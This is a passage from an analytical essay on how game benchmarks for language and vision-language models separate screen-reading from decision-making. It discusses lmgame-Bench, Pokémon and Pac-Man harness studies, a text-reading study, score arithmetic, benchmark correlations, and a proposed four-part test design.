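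Giving models the same input doesn't guarantee a fair test, though. *lmgame-Bench* found that scores could vary by more than a standard deviation between prompts that people had already refined. It therefore used an optimiser to find the prompt for each game with the best average score across its target models. In the game 2048, this reduced the variation in scores between starting prompts by 34–64%. A prompt that is best on average may still suit some models better than others.

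Time limits can have a similar effect. In the PokéAgent Challenge's other track, agents fight Pokémon battles, and the framework converts the game state to structured text for every language model. The default limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for these models. During the competition, agents that were short of time often fell back on simpler methods or lost on time, so the organisers later added a leaderboard with a much longer limit. A low rating on the original leaderboard could mean that a model was slow.

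Text-only models and VLMs can be compared if both receive only text. With the harness in *lmgame-Bench*, the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 cleared 447.3 sweets in Candy Crush, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fairly compares how they play with this table and memory. Comparing DeepSeek-R1's 447.3 with Gemini's 177.3 from screenshots would be unfair. DeepSeek-R1's blank entry for screenshots shouldn't count as a zero. Its overall average also leaves out Super Mario Bros.

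Scores from two benchmarks are rarely directly comparable, even when the game has the same name. In Sokoban, *lmgame-Bench* counts the boxes a model gets onto targets, while GridProbe counts the levels it solves, and the boards also differ. Rankings are safer to compare, provided that both benchmarks tested the same models. Karten and colleagues compared ratings for Pokémon battles with results on 49 other benchmarks, using the 16 models for which they had both. The rank correlations averaged 0.45 in absolute value, and the highest was 0.77. They call battling nearly orthogonal to existing tests, or almost unrelated to them. The highest correlation makes that too strong, although the average does suggest that the other tests miss much of what battling measures. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the form of the input, since the game, opponents and harness also differ.

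Models are hardest to compare with people, who normally play from the screen. On the Pokémon Emerald route, an average player took 1 hour 22 minutes and the best speedrunner 18 minutes. The fastest of the five language models took about 1.8 times as long as the average player, even though it also received information from the game's memory. Doing worse than people despite having extra information is evidence of a real weakness, but when a model does better, the extra information may be the reason.

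In a game that doesn't pause, even evidence that a model is behind has to be interpreted carefully. Deepest's language-model agent took 649 actions in just over two hours, or about 11.5 seconds per action, while Heatz's trained network took 1,608 actions at 1.5 seconds each. Much of Deepest's deficit was probably thinking time. Comparing action counts avoids that problem but creates another, because the competition counts each output of button presses as one action, whether it is a single press or a long walk.

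The table summarises what each input permits, assuming that the rest of the harness stays the same.

| Comparison | Same engine-read text for every model | Screenshots only | A different input for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two VLMs | Play from a correct description | Reading and play together | Complete systems only |
| Text-only model and VLM | Play from a correct description | Not possible | Complete systems only |
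| Two benchmarks | Rankings of models that took both | Rankings of models that took both | Rankings of complete systems |
| Model and people at the screen | Strongest when the model does worse | The closest match | Complete systems only |

A researcher who wants to compare planning in people and models could also give people the table. People would probably play Sokoban worse from a list of coordinates than from the screen, and their score from the list would be the right one to compare with that of a model given text.

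### What a benchmark should report

Most of the confusion above could be avoided if developers described the observation in enough detail for someone else to recreate it. A usable report would state:

- where the observation came from: the screen, the game's memory or program, or text that was already in the game
- its format, including any grid or labels drawn on a screenshot, the coordinate convention and the number of earlier observations in the prompt
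- its content, especially anything that isn't on the screen, such as unseen parts of the map, and anything already worked out, such as walkable squares or a list of choices
- who or what wrote it: fixed code, the tested model, or another model, with that model's name and version
- what else changed between conditions, such as memory, reflections, pathfinding, time limits or advice from another model or a person
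- the number of runs, their spread, what counts as one step, and the score of an agent that picks at random from the same choices

A short report could describe the conditions behind o3's leading score in Candy Crush. The model received no screenshot, only a table of the sweets and their positions that code copied from the game, and a record of recent moves and its own written reflections. It played one game of 50 moves and cleared 647 sweets, compared with an average of 116.5 for random play. A reader who knows this won't mistake 647 for a measure of how well o3 interprets images, or compare it directly with a score from screenshots.

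The simplest way to show what a model saw is to publish a complete prompt from the middle of a game, including images, along with the date of the harness. A label such as "vision-only" is no substitute for this. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze calls the label mostly a marketing term when applied to Pokémon harnesses.

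## Does a converted game measure decision-making?

A converted game measures decision-making, but the score always depends on other things too. When a model plays from a table of data read from the game engine, misreading the screen can't lower its score. The score still depends on how well the model reads the table, how much the table includes that the model would otherwise have to work out, and how the harness carries out the model's choices. In a Pac-Man study from November 2026, changing only the harness raised the same model's wins from 40 to 62 out of 64 games.

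The case for treating the score as a measure of decision-making has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To play well, a model has to read the position and choose good moves.
2. A correct table takes away the need to read the position.
3. So the score from a table measures how well the model chooses moves.

Many comparisons then add that the difference between a model's table score and its screenshot score measures its vision.

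### Play takes more than reading and deciding

The first premise leaves out memory and turning a choice into actions. Wang and colleagues measured reading and play separately in their Pac-Man study with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open vision-language model.

In a test of reading, the model transcribed 531 screenshots of a maze with 25 rows and 21 columns, and a transcript counted only if every cell was right. After training on mazes of a single size, the model got 256 right. Training on several sizes raised this to 401, and further training on questions about screenshots raised it to 427, or 80%. In a smaller test, the model got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right, but the three wrong cells were each in a different transcript, so three of the 72 transcripts counted as wrong.

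To test play without images, the researchers gave the model the maze as text, with a summary of its position, the open exits and its recent path, and it chose one direction at a time. Before training, it cleared none of 96 games. Poor vision can't explain this result, because the model had no picture to misread. After reinforcement learning on progressively harder text mazes, it cleared 78 of 96 games on eight separate test mazes. The researchers also used these mazes to pick the best version of the model, so 78 slightly overstates its performance. The training may have improved how the model read the text, how it chose moves, or both. The skill was also narrow, since two versions that had cleared 77 and 61 games cleared none at the next stage, which had larger mazes and 192 pellets instead of 118.

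In the harness test, the model received a screenshot, a summary of the game state and a menu of routes that the harness had built from the engine's data. Some routes collected pellets, some avoided ghosts and some chased vulnerable ghosts, so the harness did much of the planning before the model chose. The researchers then varied the harness's safety checks and whether it recalculated the route after every move or kept to the chosen route until that route was finished or unsafe. The table shows wins out of 64 games on one map, with three extra lives.

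| Model | Safety checks | Recalculates the route | Keeps to the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Basic | 17 | 27 |
| Original | Improved | 37 | 37 |
| Trained to read screenshots | Basic | 40 | 39 |
| Trained to read screenshots | Improved | 59 | 62 |

The improved checks account for 19 of the trained model's 22 extra wins. They look two moves ahead and make sure that the player can escape after reaching a nearby pellet. A person playing Pac-Man would consider this part of making a decision, but here ordinary code did it.

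### Reading text is still reading

A correct table prevents errors in reading the screen, but the model still has to read the table. In *lmgame-Bench*'s Blocksworld test, a small model did far worse with a character table than with prose.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) provides broader evidence from text-only situations. It tested 17 fast systems, which pick an action from a list without writing out any reasoning, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on situations from household, grid-world and cooking simulators, customer service, web browsing, coding and other tool use. For each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, asked factual questions about the same text, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

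The table shows the six most accurate systems. (JEV shares its name with the decision model that played Pokémon Red.)

| System | Situations with every fact right (%) | Wrong actions when every fact was right (%) | Wrong actions when a fact was wrong (%) | Share of all wrong actions with every fact right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 80.9 |
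| Eikos-27B | 85.0 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8 | 19.1 | 30.1 | 78.0 |
| Clef-27B | 83.3 | 20.4 | 32.2 | 76.0 |
| JEV | 83.3 | 20.8 | 38.1 | 73.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that most wrong actions follow correct reading. This would be true even if reading made no difference, because the systems read most situations correctly. Reading does make a difference, since they chose wrongly 1.6 to 2.8 times as often when they had a fact wrong, but misreadings were too rare to account for most of the errors. If JEV had read everything correctly, its error rate would have fallen only from 23.7% to about 20.8%, assuming that the situations it misread were otherwise no harder.

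The researchers replayed the cases in which GPT-6.1 read the input correctly but chose an action that was marked wrong. Its action was as good as the official answer in 34% of the household cases, 64% of the grid-world cases and 96% of the cooking cases.

The factual questions may also have missed something that the decision depended on. To rule this out, the researchers generated 1,200 situations in which four yes-or-no facts fully determined the right action. The model received a numbered list of rules and had to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV answered nearly all the questions about these facts correctly, and it chose the right action every time when it received only a list of the facts. It chose correctly 79.1% of the time when it received the full text, where the same facts were scattered among the events. It usually went wrong by skipping an earlier rule or acting on a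 true but irrelevant fact. When the researchers added JEV's own answers about the facts to the full text, its accuracy rose to 96.8%.

JEV's scores can differ by 21 points between two correct texts about the same situation, while Gemma-4-31B scored 99.1% even from the full text. GPT-6.1 also did worse from the full text (92.8%) than from the facts alone (100%), but for a different reason. In 60 of its 86 errors, it got at least one of the four facts wrong, so even a strong reasoning model sometimes misread plain text.

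A text can also contain part of the decision the model is supposed to make. JEV's accuracy on 644 household situations was 71.6%. Adding a set of relevant facts raised it by 5.3 points, while naming the next sub-goal, such as fetching a certain object, raised it by 16.3 points. A game table that listed the next target would raise the score in the same way, without making the model better at choosing targets.

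Adding correct information can also lower accuracy. When Gemma had seen one of the objects it needed but not another, a list of facts that included the places it hadn't searched lowered its accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%. Gemma went searching instead of fetching the object it had seen.

### Two models and the difference between their scores

The difference between a model's table and image scores doesn't measure how poor its vision is. If model A scores 10 from images and 60 from tables, while model B scores 30 from images and 40 from tables, the differences are 50 and 10, but A's vision isn't necessarily much worse than B's.

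A simple model shows why. Let *r* be the share of levels that a model reads correctly from the image, *t* the share it reads correctly from the table, and *d* the share it wins once it has read the level correctly. If a misreading always loses the level, then

image score = *r* × *d*

table score = *t* × *d*

difference = (*t* − *r*) × *d*

The difference depends on both how well the model reads and how well it decides (*d*). The table below gives two explanations of B's scores and adds two more invented models.

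| Model | Reads image (*r*) | Reads table (*t*) | Wins after correct reading (*d*) | Image score | Table score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 100% | 60% | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| B, first explanation | 75% | 100% | 40% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| B, second explanation | 37.5% | 50% | 80% | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 75% | 100% | 80% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| D | any | any | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C reads images exactly as well as B does under the first explanation, but C's difference is twice as large because C plays better. D can't plan at all, so it shows no difference however badly it reads images.

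Under the second explanation, B makes better decisions than A but scores 20 points lower from tables because it often misreads them. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations, so they don't establish which model makes better decisions.

Dividing the image score by the table score works a little better than subtracting, because *d* cancels out and leaves *r*/*t*. But this assumes that a misreading always loses the level, and in real games a model can misread a distant wall and still win. The ratio is also undefined for D, because both scores are zero.

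D's behavior also appears in real models. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna play 50 games of Pac-Man from images and 50 from text mazes, without extra lives. When it chose single moves, it won none in either condition. When it chose from a menu of routes, it won 10 from images and 14 from text. We can't infer anything about its vision from the zeros. The four-game difference is also hard to interpret, because the image prompts included structured data about the state and the two versions of the harness responded differently when no route looked safe.

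Very easy tasks also hide reading errors. On 300 coding problems, JEV and Gemma chose the right next action every time, even though JEV answered 85.2% of the factual questions correctly and Gemma answered 97.1%.

### Harder questions also need more reading

Another approach is to ask questions in tiers, each requiring more skills than the last. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) does this with LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about pictures of five modern board games. For the tile-laying game Kingdomino, a first-tier question might ask how many crowns are in the picture. A second-tier question might ask how many points the player's kingdom scores under the rules, and a third-tier question might ask which new tile would add the most points. The table compares the average score of nine models with the scores of hobbyist players.

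| Tier | Models (%) | Hobbyists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 63 | 96.7 |
| Applying rules | 36 | 89.1 |
| Short planning puzzles | 8 | 82.2 |

Reading errors alone could produce a decline like the one in the table, where scores fall 27 points on the rules questions and another 28 on the planning questions. Later questions usually require more reading as well as more reasoning. Counting crowns means finding one kind of symbol, while scoring the kingdom also means working out which terrain each square has and which squares touch. If a question needs two independent readings, each with a 63% chance of being right, a model that applies the rules perfectly will answer about 40% correctly. With five or six readings, it will answer about 8% correctly. LudoBench has no version with a correct written description of the board, so its scores can't be used to determine how much of the decline came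 from reading errors.

Both kinds of failure appeared in a closer look at 30 of the rules questions. With pictures of the rulebook, GPT-4o found the relevant rule for 27 questions but answered only 15 of them correctly. In one case it correctly identified what a blue concession was but counted four on the map when there were two. GPT-4o is old, and even the newest of the nine models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current, so the scores matter less than the problem with comparing tiers.

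### Do correlations show what a game measures?

If the models that do well in a game also do well on maths tests, perhaps the game measures something like mathematical ability. *lmgame-Bench* compares how eight models rank in its games with how they rank on 20 other benchmarks. It links Sokoban to maths and coding, and Ace Attorney to language. The abstract of the published version concludes that "individual games align with core LLM capabilities".

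Eight models are too few to support this. For each game, the team fitted a linear model that predicts a language model's rank from its ranks in five areas, using five weights and a constant, so it fitted six numbers to eight data points. In an ordinary fit of this size, five random predictors would explain 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The reported correlations are 0.93 for Sokoban, 0.86 for Candy Crush, 0.85 for Ace Attorney and 0.83 for Tetris. The team didn't allow negative weights, which lowers the correlation expected by chance, but the reported correlations are still much less impressive than they look.

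The weights also change when the predictors do. In a second fit, the team replaced language and physics with knowledge and puzzles.

| Predictor | Sokoban, first fit | Sokoban, second fit | Tetris, first fit | Tetris, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.41 | | 1.76 | |
| Physics | 1.01 | | 0.00 | |
| Knowledge | | 1.30 | | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | | 2.43 | | 6.56 |
| Visual | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
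| Maths | 2.16 | 1.73 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| Coding | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.22 | 0.46 |

Tetris looks like a test of maths and coding in the first fit, but almost entirely like a test of puzzle-solving in the second. The weight of visual ability in Sokoban falls from 0.81 to 0.01 between the two fits. Models that are good in one area tend to be good in the others, so weight can shift between areas without making the predictions much worse.

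The printed list of benchmark ranks also has a problem. It is labelled "1 = best", but it puts o3 last on most tests of knowledge and Llama 4 Maverick first. Reversing the order doesn't fix this, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then be the best at competition maths, ahead of o3. The model names are probably in the wrong columns. The mistake may affect only the printed list, but it prevents readers from checking the fits.

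A training experiment in the same paper is more informative because it tests whether training on one task changes scores on others. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sokoban levels raised its Sokoban score from 11.3% to 24.2%. Its score on maths word problems went from 89.5% to 89.0%, and its score on writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Training on the maths problems improved its Sokoban play little or not at all. The experiment used one small model, which had little room to improve at the maths problems, but the result suggests that Sokoban and these maths and coding tests draw on fairly different skills, even if the same models tend to do well at both.

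### A test that separates the skills

To find out why a model loses, a benchmark has to measure reading directly and then change the input one step at a time. Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction in *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* by scoring perception, question answering, rule following and full play as separate tasks. A fuller test would have four parts:

1. Ask the model factual questions about positions, once from screenshots and once from tables, and score both sets of answers.
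2. Have it play from screenshots.
3. Have it write down what it sees in each screenshot, then play from its own text without the picture.
4. Have it play from a true table with the same format and the same kinds of facts as its own text.

Suppose a model scores 30 from screenshots, 45 from its own text and 70 from the true table. The last two inputs differ only in accuracy, so misreadings lower its score by about 25 points. The rise from 30 to 45 means the model plays better once it has written the position down, as Claude 4 Sonnet did in *See, Symbolize, Act*. That study always showed the frame along with the self-written list, so it had no equivalent of part 3. The true-table score is still 30 points short of 100 because of bad decisions, misread tables, poor memory or limits of the harness. The questions about tables in part 1 would show whether misread tables are a likely cause, and would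 also separate the two explanations of model B's scores.

The true table must not include facts that the screen doesn't show. Otherwise, the difference between parts 3 and 4 reflects both misreading and missing information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) makes the same argument about a simulated supply business, in which hidden problems such as a failing supplier show up only through noisy weekly reports. It compares each model with a reference program that receives the same reports, because a program with access to the hidden facts would have an advantage that skill could not match. The reference program does know the simulation's exact probabilities, which the models receive only as a rough description. A score of 1 matches the reference program, and 0 matches a simple rule that ignores the warning signs. Four models noticed 84–88% of the hidden problems, but their scores ranged from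 0.62 to −0.23, so noticing a problem was clearly not enough to handle it well.

One input can easily include motion that the other leaves out. In four Pac-Man games, Wang and colleagues recorded 431 moments at which the agent had the positions of the player and the pellets exactly right. In 291 of them, it didn't know which way at least one active ghost was heading. In 292 of the 431, the harness's safety check rejected every move it tested. Supplying the true headings cut this number to 92, while supplying more precise positions made no difference. If the true table listed headings and the model's own text didn't, the effect of the missing headings would be counted as a reading error, even though the model may have had no way to get them from a single screenshot.

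The rest of the harness has to stay the same, including the rules, actions, memory and time limits. Part 3 also needs an extra model call for every screenshot, so the other conditions should get one too, perhaps to think about the move.

How the harness stores the model's reading of the screen also matters. In an early version of the Pac-Man agent, the model placed the player one cell too far to the right, on a wall. The harness treated the player's cell as floor, so it deleted the wall from its map and didn't restore it when the next reading was correct. That version won none of 64 games with three extra lives, compared with 57 when the harness used engine data. A later version kept walls separate from moving figures and received more feedback about the player's movements. It won 55 games, compared with 60 using engine data. A designer who tested only the early version could easily have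 blamed the model's vision for the whole gap.

The difference between 55 and 60 wins in 64 games could be due to chance, and many benchmarks play far fewer games. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two scores near 50% takes roughly 400 games in each condition, or fewer if every condition uses the same levels. The levels should also be hard enough that the model sometimes fails with the true table and easy enough that it sometimes wins.
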